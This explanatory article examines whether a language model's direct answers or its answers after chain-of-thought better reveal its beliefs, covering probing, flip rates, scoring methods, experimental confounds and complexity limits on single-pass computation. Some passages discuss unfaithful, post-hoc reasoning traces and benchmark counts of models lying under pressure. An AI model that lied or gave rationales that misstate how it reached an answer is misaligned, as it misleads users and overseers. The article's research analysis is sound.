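# Direct answers and answers after chain-of-thought as measures of what a language model believes

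## What a direct answer and a reasoned answer are

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. It can answer the same question in two ways. It can give a direct answer, with no written reasoning before it, or write out its reasoning first and then give a reasoned answer. The two answers often agree. When they differ, anyone who wants to know what the model believes has to decide which to take as evidence.

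In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed DeepSeek-R1 through a multiple-choice question about what Python 3 outputs for `print tuple[0]` when `tuple` holds `('abcd', 786, 2.23, 'John', 70.2)`. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity and predicts which option the model will end up choosing. At the start of the reasoning, the probe favoured option B, the answer in Python 2. Its confidence in B climbed to 90% as the model went through the options one by one. At the 38th step, the model considered the difference between the two versions (in Python 3 `print` needs brackets, so the line is an error), and both the written reasoning and the probe moved away from B.

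A probe reading is a prediction, and R1 never printed B as its answer, but it probably would have if the researchers had made it answer immediately. It is unclear whether R1 believed B until step 38. It had presumably seen the Python 3 rule many times in training, so perhaps it knew the right answer in some sense all along and had not yet applied the rule. Or perhaps it had no belief about this particular line of code until the reasoning produced one.

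Being correct more often would not make reasoned answers a better measure of belief. People believe false things, and a quick wrong answer may be a good guide to what someone thinks. Reasoning also doesn't always improve accuracy. In the commonsense tests in *BrainBench* (2026), it raised GPT-5.4's score by 26.7 percentage points on questions about social intent but lowered scores in several other categories, apparently by leading the model to abandon correct first answers.

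### How a model produces each answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. A forward pass runs the text so far through all the layers of the network once and produces a probability for every token that could come next. After a multiple-choice question, "B" might get a probability of 0.6 and "D" 0.3, with the rest spread over all the other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs another pass over the longer text.

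For a direct answer, all the work has to fit into the passes over the question itself, because the next token is already the answer. For a reasoned answer the model first writes a chain-of-thought, or trace, which may run to thousands of tokens. Every one of those tokens becomes input to the passes after it, so the model can put an intermediate result on the page and pick it up again later. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write this as a process in two stages, with Q for the question, R for the reasoning and A for the answer:

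P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

To give a reasoned answer, the model first generates reasoning from the question, then generates an answer from the question and the reasoning. On another run it may write different reasoning, which may lead to a different answer, so the probability of a given reasoned answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written. The model can also write one-sided reasoning, or write decent reasoning and then give an answer that contradicts it.

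Chain-of-thought began as a way of prompting. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports experiments in which models solved school math word problems step by step. In 7 of 50 problems that the model got right, the written steps had noticeable flaws. The paper also reports that a model could reach the right answer by a wrong route much more easily on multiple-choice questions. Because of such mismatches, researchers use the term faithfulness for the degree to which a trace states the factors that actually produced the answer.

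Developers have since trained models to write traces. An instruction-tuned model is a text predictor trained on example responses and human feedback until it follows requests, and it writes a trace if asked. Further reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, turns such a model into a reasoning model that writes long traces unprompted. A distilled model learns by imitating the traces and answers of a stronger reasoning model. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares all three kinds, including one of each based on Alibaba's Qwen models: Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (instruction-tuned), QwQ-32B (reasoning) and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled).

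How well a direct answer shows what a model believes depends on the kind of model. Instruction-tuned models routinely answer questions without reasoning first. Distilled models are trained to answer at the end of a reasoning trace, and Boppana and colleagues suspect that small distilled models do badly when their reasoning is cut off abruptly because training never prepared them for this. A poor direct answer from such a model may only reflect the unfamiliar format.

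Many current models have a thinking mode, which makes the model write a trace before it answers and which users can turn off or down. This makes it possible to compare answers from the same network with and without a trace. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, made this comparison on five models from five companies and found that the setting works differently at each. Thinking can't be turned off in Google's Gemini 3 Flash, only set to "minimal". The thinking condition used each model's lightest thinking setting, except for GPT-5.5, which was set to medium. In that condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 reasoning tokens per question, about a sentence, while Qwen3.5-397B averaged 2,639, or several pages.

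Turning thinking off does not guarantee a direct answer either. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tests six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. With thinking off, most of the models mostly gave a bare answer to yes-or-no questions. As the range of possible answers widened, they more often wrote relevant text before the answer, including explicit steps of inference. Asking for step-by-step work also brought back visible reasoning while thinking was still off. An experiment that compares "thinking on" with "thinking off" may therefore be comparing a long reasoning trace with a short one.

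### A working sense of belief

Interpreting these experiments requires a working definition of belief. Here, a model believes something if it has a stable tendency to answer and act as if that thing were true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, give the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France. It names Paris when asked for the capital, and gives directions to Paris when asked how to get to the capital from the south of France. Their definition also requires that the model be under no pressure to deceive, since otherwise its answer may be a lie.

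*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a similar definition, taken from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, which depends on whether a model consistently gives the same content when asked. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets a higher bar for states inside the network, which must be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and must play a role in what the model goes on to do. Philosophers dispute whether a model that meets such standards really believes anything. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out the quick argument that it does (models know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing is a kind of believing) and the obvious worry that a person can learn a fact from a model without the model knowing it, just as one can learn the time of a train from a timetable.

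A model may have a stable tendency to answer B immediately and an equally stable tendency to answer D after reasoning. Both tendencies satisfy the modest definition, which provides no basis for choosing between them.

Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made with the intent that the listener take it as true. To count lies, they need a readout, a procedure for getting an answer from the model that they can treat as its belief. They ask the model a neutral question about the topic three times and, for yes-or-no matters, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has "no belief" and do not count a lie.

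Suppose a model's direct answer to a factual question is false, its reasoned answer is true, and it asserts the false answer under pressure from a user. The model was honest but mistaken if we take the direct answer as its belief, and it lied if we take the reasoned answer. A similar effect may already influence comparisons between models. Ren and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 lied on 42.9% of their examples and DeepSeek-V3 on 53.5%, but R1 writes out its reasoning by default and V3 does not, so I would not attribute the whole gap to a difference in honesty.

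Consistency scores have the same problem. Madur gave models groups of three scenarios that differ only in who is involved, and DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict changed within three of ten groups with thinking off and one of ten with thinking on. But when he presented ten scenarios in two wordings each, the same model gave matching verdicts on all ten with thinking off and on nine with it on. These samples are tiny, and a difference of one pair means very little. One of the groups is also a doubtful test, because it compares parents who steal food for hungry children with a well-off professional who is "simply not paying", and different verdicts there seem reasonable. Even so, we can't say how consistent DeepSeek-V3.1 is without specifying whether we mean its direct answers or its answers after reasoning.

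Researchers disagree about which answer to use as a measure of a model's beliefs. Wan and colleagues use the probabilities of the direct answer as a proxy for the model's internal beliefs, though they grant that the beliefs themselves are impossible to measure. Boppana and colleagues train their probe to predict the final answer, so the belief they track is in effect the reasoned answer, predicted before the model gives it.

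### Three accounts of what a trace does

The choice between a direct answer and a reasoned answer as a measure of belief depends on what happens while the model writes its chain of thought. On the **reporting account**, the chain of thought states a belief that the model already held. For example, a model asked for the capital of France may write a paragraph about French cities and government before it names Paris, but it had that answer from the start and writing the paragraph didn't change it.

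On the **inference account**, the model has what it needs to reach an answer and uses the trace to work it out. For example, a model that can add might find 3,847 + 2,916 + 5,408 + 7,233 by going through 6,763 and 12,171 to reach 19,404. The total follows from what the model had before the trace, but the model need not have already contained it.

On the **construction account**, the trace creates an answer that did not exist before, even implicitly. Moral dilemmas are natural examples. In one from *Think Before You Lie* (2026), someone has received credit for a teammate's work and will lose a raise if they admit it. The model would have no stored verdict on this case, and perhaps no set of principles that determines one. It would bring up loyalty or the money while reasoning, and form a verdict based on whichever considerations came up. In the paper's experiments, some choices changed from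 deceptive to honest after reasoning, and others changed from honest to deceptive.

The accounts predict different patterns of disagreement between the direct and reasoned answers. The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the two answers differ. Models pick their words partly at random, so even two answers taken in the same way will sometimes differ, and the rate at which they do is the noise floor. If traces report, the flip rate should be at the noise floor. If they infer, flips should be concentrated on questions that need several steps, and should tend towards the answer the model's premises imply, such as 19,404 for the sum. If they construct, flips should appear where nothing settles the question and should not tend towards any such answer. Two reasoned answers to the same dilemma should then also disagree with each other, which raises the noise floor, so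 a flip rate barely above it cannot rule out construction.

Another test is paraphrase consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer to differently worded versions of one question. A stored belief should survive rewording whether the model answers directly or after reasoning. On the inference account, the reasoned answer should be more consistent, because a sum has the same total however it is phrased, whereas an immediate guess can change with the phrasing. On the construction account, reasoning may make answers less consistent, because a small change of wording can decide which consideration the model mentions first, and the rest of the trace builds on it.

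In early answering, also called forced answering, the researcher cuts a trace short and makes the model answer from what it has written so far. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cuts traces after every sentence to look for post-hoc reasoning, meaning a trace the model writes when its answer is in effect already determined. On the reporting account, the model should give the same answer wherever the cut falls, even before the first word. On the inference account, it should guess until the step that decides the matter and give a settled answer after it. On the construction account, the answer should drift with the text, and several traces for one question may settle at different points on different answers. The place of the cut matters in the Python question, where stopping R1 just before step 38 would probably have produced B, and with more confidence than stopping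 it at the start.

All of these tests can mislead. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that an unchanged answer does not prove that the reasoning had no effect, since the model may have weighed alternatives in the trace and returned to its first answer. They therefore also track the model's confidence in its final answer from step to step, expecting it to stay flat if the reasoning is post-hoc and to change if the reasoning is genuine. The model may also work out a short sum while processing the question, and this inference looks from outside exactly like a report. A verdict constructed on the spot can also look like a report. A model trained into a strong habit of putting fairness above money might reach the same verdict on the teammate's credit every time, in any wording, with or without a trace. By the working definition that verdict is a belief, although the model may never have held it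 before someone asked.

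## How each answer is obtained and scored

A flip rate depends on the researcher's method as well as on the model. If some of the direct answers include reasoning, the rate will probably be too low. If each reasoned answer comes from a single run, the rate includes random variation between runs.

### Getting a direct answer

The obvious way to get a direct answer is to ask for one. *Thinking Inertia* gave six models, with thinking off or at its lowest setting, the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." GPT-5.5 judged whether the text before each answer contained a step of inference. The instruction reduced the share of responses that did from 5.15% to 0.12% on yes-or-no questions, from 45.57% to 5.39% on multiple-choice questions, and from 99.69% to 62.00% on open-ended maths problems. Accuracy on the maths problems also fell, by about 15 percentage points on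 average in the five models that allow users to turn thinking off completely. So the instruction works well when the model only has to pick an option, but much less well when it has to produce the answer itself.

A model can answer a question directly in one format and work through it in another. The researchers rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in two other formats, a yes-or-no check of a proposed answer and an open question. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B wrote out some reasoning in 36.90% of its responses to the yes-or-no versions, 86.95% for the multiple-choice versions and 90.14% for the open ones.

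Instructions to answer directly work worst on models trained to always reason. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) told two versions of Qwen3-4B to output only the final number for 500 grade-school maths problems. The instruction-tuned version wrote 24 tokens on average, while the reasoning version wrote 575.

Researchers can also prefill the model's reply, which means writing the start of it themselves so that the model has to continue from there. Reasoning models put their traces between a marker that opens a thinking block and one that closes it, so a researcher can prefill a block that is already closed and let the model write what comes next.

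Alibaba built this method into its Qwen3 models, which have a thinking and a non-thinking mode in the same network. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), each response in the non-thinking training examples began with an empty thinking block. When a user turns thinking off, the software inserts the same empty block, and, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains, the model has learned to respond directly after it. This makes the comparison between modes unusually clean, since *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) finds that their full inputs differ only in the empty block.

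Other models have not had this training. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) gave a distilled model a fabricated thinking block containing one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," to test whether it could solve hard problems without its long trace. It often could, but it wrote out a step-by-step solution after the block and still used between a fifth and a half of the tokens it used with thinking on, so a study of belief would be measuring a short reasoned answer.

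Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, used the same fabricated block on three models and counted how often each one resumed reasoning anyway. QwQ-32B did so on 349 of 1,319 grade-school problems, 382 of 500 competition problems and 28 of 30 problems from the AIME, a hard American contest. Qwen3-32B did so on 30, 84 and 18 of the same problems, respectively. They also measured how improbable the inserted sentence was under each model. For Qwen3-32B, it was about 42% more surprising, on average, on the questions where the model later resumed reasoning.

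These failures affect the flip rate because they occur mostly on hard questions. Discarding the failed runs leaves direct answers mainly to easy questions, where chain-of-thought changes fewer answers. Keeping them means counting answers with visible reasoning as direct. Either choice probably makes direct answers and answers after chain-of-thought look more alike than they are.

Adding an answer-only instruction to a closed thinking block makes responses much shorter. When Singh and colleagues used both with the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, its median response was 6 tokens long. With the closed block and an ordinary prompt, its median response to a set of yes-or-no questions was 1,012 tokens.

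*Thinking Inertia* also tests a prefill that starts the answer with the words "The answer is" and an open box for the model to fill. This leaves almost no room to reason first, though some responses put the working inside the box or gave a corrected answer after it. The scoring used whatever came first. On open-ended maths, the mean accuracy of four models fell from 83.78% with thinking turned off to 32.76% with the prefill, while on yes-or-no questions it fell from 83.85% to 74.66%. Some of that loss may come from the unfamiliar format, but most of it probably reflects work the models had been doing in the visible text of their supposedly non-thinking answers.

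For closed commercial models, researchers usually have to rely on the provider's setting for turning reasoning off. They can see the output text and the number of reasoning tokens billed, but they can't inspect what the setting does.

### Reading the probabilities of the options

A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can obtain an answer without generating text. The prompt contains the question and the labelled options and ends where the answer would begin. The researcher runs one forward pass and reads the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *S1Arena-MM* with 21 models that take images and video as well as text. For two models that think by default, they ended the prompt with an empty thinking block.

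This method guarantees that no written reasoning comes before the answer. However, the probabilities may not match what the model would have written. Chat models often start with a word such as "Sure", or refuse to answer, so the probabilities of the letters at the start of the reply may not predict the eventual choice well. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found mismatches between the most probable letter and the written answer even when they told models to begin with the letter. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares accuracy under the two scoring methods for four chat models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Gemma-7B scored 30.2% by first-token probabilities and 50.8% by its written answers, while one Mistral model scored 53.2% and 53.6%. These models are old and small, and the gap may well be narrower in current ones, but it has to be checked for each model.

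Some newer models, called System-1 models, return only option probabilities. OpenAI's Decisions API is one example. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten System-1 models and found that the largest were at least as accurate as fast closed language models on decisions outside interactive tasks. However, System-1 models are a poor guide to what an ordinary model believes, because training for quick decisions changes the answers. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a video shows a pedestrian by a road, and the question is whether the pedestrian will start to cross within two seconds. Qwen3.8-27B gave "yes" a probability of 0.27, while a System-1 model built from it gave 0.85.

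To turn raw probabilities into a measure of belief, Wan and colleagues score the words of each option. For an option A_i that is T_i tokens long, the score is the average log-probability of its tokens:

s_i = (1 / T_i) × Σ_t log P(token t of A_i | Q, earlier tokens of A_i)

Averaging stops a long option from losing merely because it has more tokens. The scores then become probabilities that add up to 1:

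P(A_i | Q) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Lin and colleagues use the second formula too, with the log-probability of the single label as the score.

In an invented example, a model gives "B" a probability of 0.60, "D" 0.30, and "A" and "C" 0.03 each, with 0.04 left for all other tokens. Dividing each letter's probability by the four letters' total of 0.96 gives 0.625 for B, 0.3125 for D, and about 0.03 each for A and C.

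Wan and colleagues measure the strength of the belief by the entropy of these probabilities, which shows how spread out they are. With n options:

H = −(1 / log n) × Σ_i P(A_i | Q) log P(A_i | Q)

Dividing the entropy by log n puts it between 0, when one option has all the probability, and 1, when all the options are equally likely. The invented example gives 0.63, a fairly weak belief in B. If B had probability 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, the normalized entropy would be 0.12.

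Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right, so Wan and colleagues add a second measure, the log-probability of the most probable wrong option minus that of the correct one. If D is correct in the example, the difference is log 2, or about 0.69, so the model favors a wrong option. A large positive value means the model is confidently wrong.

Normalising also hides how much total probability the model gave the options. If the model had given "B" 0.006, "D" 0.003 and the other letters 0.0003 each, with nearly all the rest on "Sure", the normalised probabilities and the entropy would be the same as before. Wan and colleagues therefore also look at the log of the options' total probability before normalising when they compare models. This separates a model that treats every option as plausible from one that treats none as plausible.

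Low entropy shows that the model strongly favours one answer to one wording of a question. This is weaker evidence of belief than it may seem, because the working definition of belief requires a stable tendency across situations.

### One reasoned answer or many

A reasoned answer is harder to score because its probability is an average over all the traces the model might write. With q for the question, r for a trace and a for an answer:

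P(a | q) = Σ_r P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

The probability of answer a after chain-of-thought is a sum over possible traces. Each term is the probability that the model writes a given trace times the probability that it then answers a. The sum need not equal the probability that the model answers a directly.

The teammate's-credit dilemma illustrates the formula. Suppose the person can tell the manager the truth (A), keep quiet (B), or talk to the teammate first and let them decide (C). Suppose also that the model's traces fall into three kinds, depending on which consideration appears first. All the numbers in this table are invented.

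| What the trace starts from | Chance of this kind of trace | A: tell the manager | B: keep quiet | C: talk to the teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| The lost raise | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Trouble within the team | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Sum over traces | 1.00 | 0.265 | 0.335 | 0.400 |

Assume first that the software always picks the most probable answer once the trace is finished. If a researcher runs the model once, the most likely kind of trace is one about honesty, which leads to answer A. A majority vote over a hundred runs will almost certainly give B, because the other two kinds of trace both lead to B and together make up 60% of runs. The full sum gives C, which is not the most probable answer after any trace but is a strong second after all of them.

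If the software instead picks the answer at random according to the probabilities, a vote over a very large number of runs will give C, as the sum does. A vote over a few runs often won't. With three runs, C gets at least two votes only about 35% of the time, and all three answers differ about 21% of the time.

Suppose the model's direct answer is C. A researcher using the sum would record agreement, while one using the single run or the hundred-run vote would record a flip. I think the sum best summarizes how reasoning affects the model's answer, because it keeps the information that C had support throughout. But the vote is closer to what users see, and any disagreement among the three methods is worth reporting. The methods can disagree only when different traces lead to different answers, which the construction account predicts for questions like this one.

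Researchers cannot add up every possible trace, so they estimate the sum by sampling traces, reading the option probabilities after each, and averaging them. This requires access to the probabilities, so studies of closed models often have to count answers instead. Madur took three samples per scenario in each mode and compared the majority verdicts.

Studies that read probabilities often use only one trace per question. Wan and colleagues generate a trace, add it to the input, and score the options in the same way as for the direct answer. Using the same scoring for both answers is good practice, but the result is P(a | q, r) for a single trace r, and another trace could have given quite different probabilities.

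Lin and colleagues also sampled one trace per question. They found that thinking worsened most models' Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between the probabilities and the correct answer. Averaging the probabilities over several traces might have recovered some of the loss, because the Brier score of averaged probabilities is never worse than the average of the separate Brier scores.

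### What spoils the comparison

Even when both answers come from the same network, differences in the set-up can create flips or hide them.

A model may have an option-letter bias, such as favouring "A" whichever option it labels. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "A" a probability of 0.97 both when A is Paris and when the options are swapped so that A is Lyon. The entropy is very low both times, but the answers don't show a belief about the capital. The bias will probably affect direct answers more, because a chain of thought usually names an option by its content before the model has to choose a letter. A researcher who sees the two kinds of answer differ could then wrongly conclude that reasoning changed the model's belief. The remedy is to present the options in several orders and average the probability of each option, rather than each letter, across them.

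Differences between prompts can also distort a score. Singh and colleagues scored whether a model's response to a neutral prompt looks more like its step-by-step reasoning or more like its answer-only responses. At first, they inserted the closed thinking block, which was meant to stop the reasoning, only in the answer-only condition. Simple sums such as 8 × 6 then scored 2.146 and multi-step word problems scored 1.018, as if the model reasoned more about the simple sums. When they inserted the block in the neutral condition too, the order reversed, with 1.174 for the sums and 2.372 for the word problems.

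Madur avoided this by using one prompt in both modes. The prompt asks for the verdict first, then two or three sentences of reasoning. If it had asked for the reasoning first, the "instant" answers would have come after reasoning.

Limits on length can also produce false flips. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 1,319 grade-school maths problems with a cap on total output. At 256 tokens, the model got 87.5% right with thinking off and 18.0% with thinking on, because 98.6% of the thinking responses hit the cap. The few that finished were all correct. Thinking mode caught up only at a cap of 2,048 tokens. When an unfinished response contained no clearer answer, the scoring program took the last number in it. Comparing the two modes at 256 tokens would therefore give a high flip rate, mostly from intermediate results scored as answers.

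Madur set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero for the Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models. For Claude and GPT-5.5 he used the providers' defaults, partly because Anthropic's thinking mode does not allow zero. In each of the ten combinations of model and mode, between 0 and 7 of the 100 verdicts varied across three samples. This noise is noticeable compared with the single-digit flip rates he reports.

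### How much reasoning "thinking" buys

The hardest thing to match across models is the amount of reasoning. The full figures for Madur's five models are very uneven.

| Model | Setting for "instant" | Setting for "thinking" | Mean reasoning tokens per call | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | thinking not requested | on, up to 1,024 tokens | 33 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | effort "none" | effort "medium" | 84 | 63 |
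| Gemini 3 Flash | level "minimal" | level "low" | 532 | 246 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | off | on | 912 | 406 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | off | on | 2,639 | 783 |

Qwen used 80 times as many reasoning tokens per call as Claude. Madur warns that differences between models therefore combine the effect of turning reasoning on with the effect of how much each model reasons. The standard deviation of Claude's token count is also larger than the mean, which suggests that it wrote almost nothing before answering many of the questions. If Claude's verdicts rarely changed, its beliefs might have been stable or it might have barely reasoned, and the comparison doesn't show which.

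Comparisons within one model only partly avoid the problem, although Madur argues that they do avoid it because each model serves as its own control. We cannot infer from a small difference between Claude's two modes what 2,000 tokens of reasoning would have done. Gemini 3 Flash has no setting that turns thinking off, so its answers after minimal and low thinking cannot be compared with a direct answer. Madur chose Flash because the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did not offer the "minimal" setting.

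Madur ran the experiment in April 2026. Anthropic has since recommended a different way of controlling Claude's thinking, so repeating it with the current recommended settings might lead to quite different amounts of reasoning.

A sound comparison of direct and reasoned answers should keep these things the same in both conditions:

- the model itself, including its version, provider and temperature
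- the wording of the question, and the options in the same order or the same set of orders
- the answer format, the rule for extracting the answer, and any text inserted into the model's reply
- the scoring method and the number of samples, so that votes are compared with votes and probabilities with probabilities
- a length limit high enough for every trace to finish

Only the reasoning should differ, and the researcher should count its tokens in both conditions, including any that appear in the supposedly direct answers.

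## What a model cannot work out without writing steps

Even when an experimenter keeps everything else the same, a model answering directly is still limited to a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the problem is, and some problems need more. A wrong direct answer to such a problem may show nothing about what the model believes.

### Layers and written tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token, a layer combines the previous layer's results for that token and the tokens before it, so only higher layers can use an intermediate result. Suppose the question is when the director of *Jaws* was born, and the model identifies Steven Spielberg at layer 40. If it can only look up his birth year around layer 20, it has the name too late to look up the year.

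A model processes the tokens of a question in parallel. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer question as making the computation wider but not deeper. A model with 64 layers can do at most 64 layers' worth of steps that depend on one another, however long the question is.

Writing a token gets around the limit, because the token enters at the first layer on the next pass. Once the model has written "Spielberg", every layer can use the name, including the ones that hold his birth year. A trace of 1,000 tokens gives the model 1,000 passes, each of which can build on the last.

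### What fits into one pass

Computer scientists study limits like this with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that computes an output from the input bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path through it. Depth measures how long a calculation takes when any number of gates can work at the same time.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length n (as n² or n³, for example, but not as 2ⁿ). Each gate may read any number of inputs, and some may be majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates make counting possible, so TC0 includes adding a long list of numbers, multiplying and sorting.

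In NC1, each gate reads only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of levels. NC1 contains all of TC0, as well as the problem of evaluating any logical formula. P, which contains both, is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. Most theorists expect each class to be strictly larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it.

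Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier proof that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that the precision of each stored number, in bits, grows only as the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to count positions in the text.

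They then ask what written steps add. They write CoT(t(n)) for the problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens before it answers an input of length n, and show that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

If a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer, can solve a problem in t(n) steps, some transformer can solve it by writing t(n) tokens. A transformer that writes t(n) tokens can solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve with roughly t(n) cells of memory.

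| Tokens written before the answer | What some transformer can then solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Sorting a list |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with about log n cells of memory | Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where so few steps help |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do | Tracking an object through a long list of moves |
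| About n² | Some problems on networks as well | Whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Whether a set of if-then rules is consistent |

The limits in this table hold for ordinary transformers. The positive results need some idealised features, such as attention that is spread equally over the tokens it reads and ignores the rest. They also guarantee only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. Merrill and Sabharwal credit Feng and colleagues (2023) with an earlier, similar result, in which written steps let a transformer solve a problem in modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock) that it probably can't solve without them.

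*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) makes the stricter assumption that the number of bits used to store each number doesn't grow with the length of the input. Such a transformer, answering directly, can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve.

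The difference in precision matters a great deal for parity, the question of whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. It has been proven, without relying on any conjecture, that AC0 does not include parity. He and colleagues point out that a fixed-depth model limited to AC0 is therefore hardly better than a coin toss when it answers directly about a long random string. With logarithmic precision, the model could count the 1s.

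### Multiplying permutations of five objects

A permutation is a rearrangement, and multiplying permutations means carrying out one after another. Suppose five cards lie in the order A B C D E, and the model has to say where they end up after a list of shuffles:

1. Move the first card to the end: B C D E A
2. Swap the first two cards: C B D E A
3. Reverse the row: A E D B C
4. Move the first card to the end: E D B C A
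5. Swap the first two cards: D E B C A

Each written line depends only on the line before it and the next instruction. A list of a thousand shuffles would need a thousand lines, but the last line would be no harder to write than the first.

A model that answers directly has to reach the result without writing any of these lines. The order of the shuffles matters. Starting from A B C D E, moving the first card to the end and then swapping the first two gives C B D E A, while doing the swap first gives A C D E B. If the order didn't matter, the model could count how often each kind of shuffle appears and combine the totals, which is possible in TC0.

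Combining the shuffles in pairs is faster than going one line at a time. Two neighbouring shuffles have the same effect as a single shuffle, which one can work out without knowing the order of the cards beforehand. One can then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so eight shuffles take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. This puts the problem in NC1, but the number of rounds still grows with the list, so a network with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few.

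A theorem David Barrington proved in 1989 gives reason to think there is no cleverer method. Any problem in NC1 can be translated into composing a list of permutations of five objects. If a fixed-depth circuit with majority gates could compose such lists at every length, it could handle everything in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. So unless the two classes are equal, a model of fixed depth cannot answer directly for lists of arbitrary length.

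This requires at least five objects. The order of shuffles also matters with three or four, but those problems break down into parts that a fixed-depth circuit can solve by counting.

So far, this only means that a direct answer must fail on some lists, which might be rare. He and colleagues show that the failure is much broader, assuming a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. They use the 60 arrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. On long random lists of these, no fixed-depth circuit can do noticeably better than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

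Their proof turns any list into a random one. Take a list of permutations g₁, …, gₙ, choose random permutations h₀, …, hₙ, and replace each gᵢ with

hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ hᵢ

where hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ undoes hᵢ₋₁. In the product of the new list, each h in the middle cancels against its own inverse, which leaves h₀⁻¹ (g₁ ⋯ gₙ) hₙ. The new list is completely random, so a circuit with an edge on random lists has the same edge here. Anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can convert its answer into an estimate for the original list. Many repetitions with fresh random choices would then reveal the correct answer for every list, including the hardest, which the conjecture rules out.

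He and colleagues also trained small transformers on this task. Those that wrote out the running product got every length right, up to 128 permutations. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Transformers trained to answer directly could track only the first part of a long list, about 8 permutations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

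Much larger models did worse. The researchers gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the same problem in words, as a series of 4 to 16 rotations of an object. Without a reasoning trace, no model got more than 3% right for any number of rotations. With its full reasoning trace, the largest model got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight.

A four-layer network can follow 30 permutations, so a lack of layers can't explain why a far deeper model fails at four. The word version is harder because the model has to look up each rotation in a long table in the prompt, but Qwen3 more likely fails because its training never produced a way to do the task in a single pass. Actual models fail well before they reach the limit that the theorems describe.

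### Questions that combine two or more facts

The question about the director of *Jaws* needs two facts, so researchers call it a two-hop question. Testing whether a model can combine the facts without writing is harder than it looks. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might get this right just because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear together. They therefore removed questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training data.

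Researchers can also exclude shortcuts by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were made up but could succeed when one was real.

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) give the most recent figures in *ImplicitHop*, which tested 15 open models with reasoning off. For one set of questions, they built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, and left out any chain that a model could answer without combining facts. They also dropped a chain for any model that got one of the chain's single-fact questions wrong.

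Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered 37–64% of two-hop questions correctly from memory. On questions with four or more hops, they got at most 12% right, although they could recall every fact involved.

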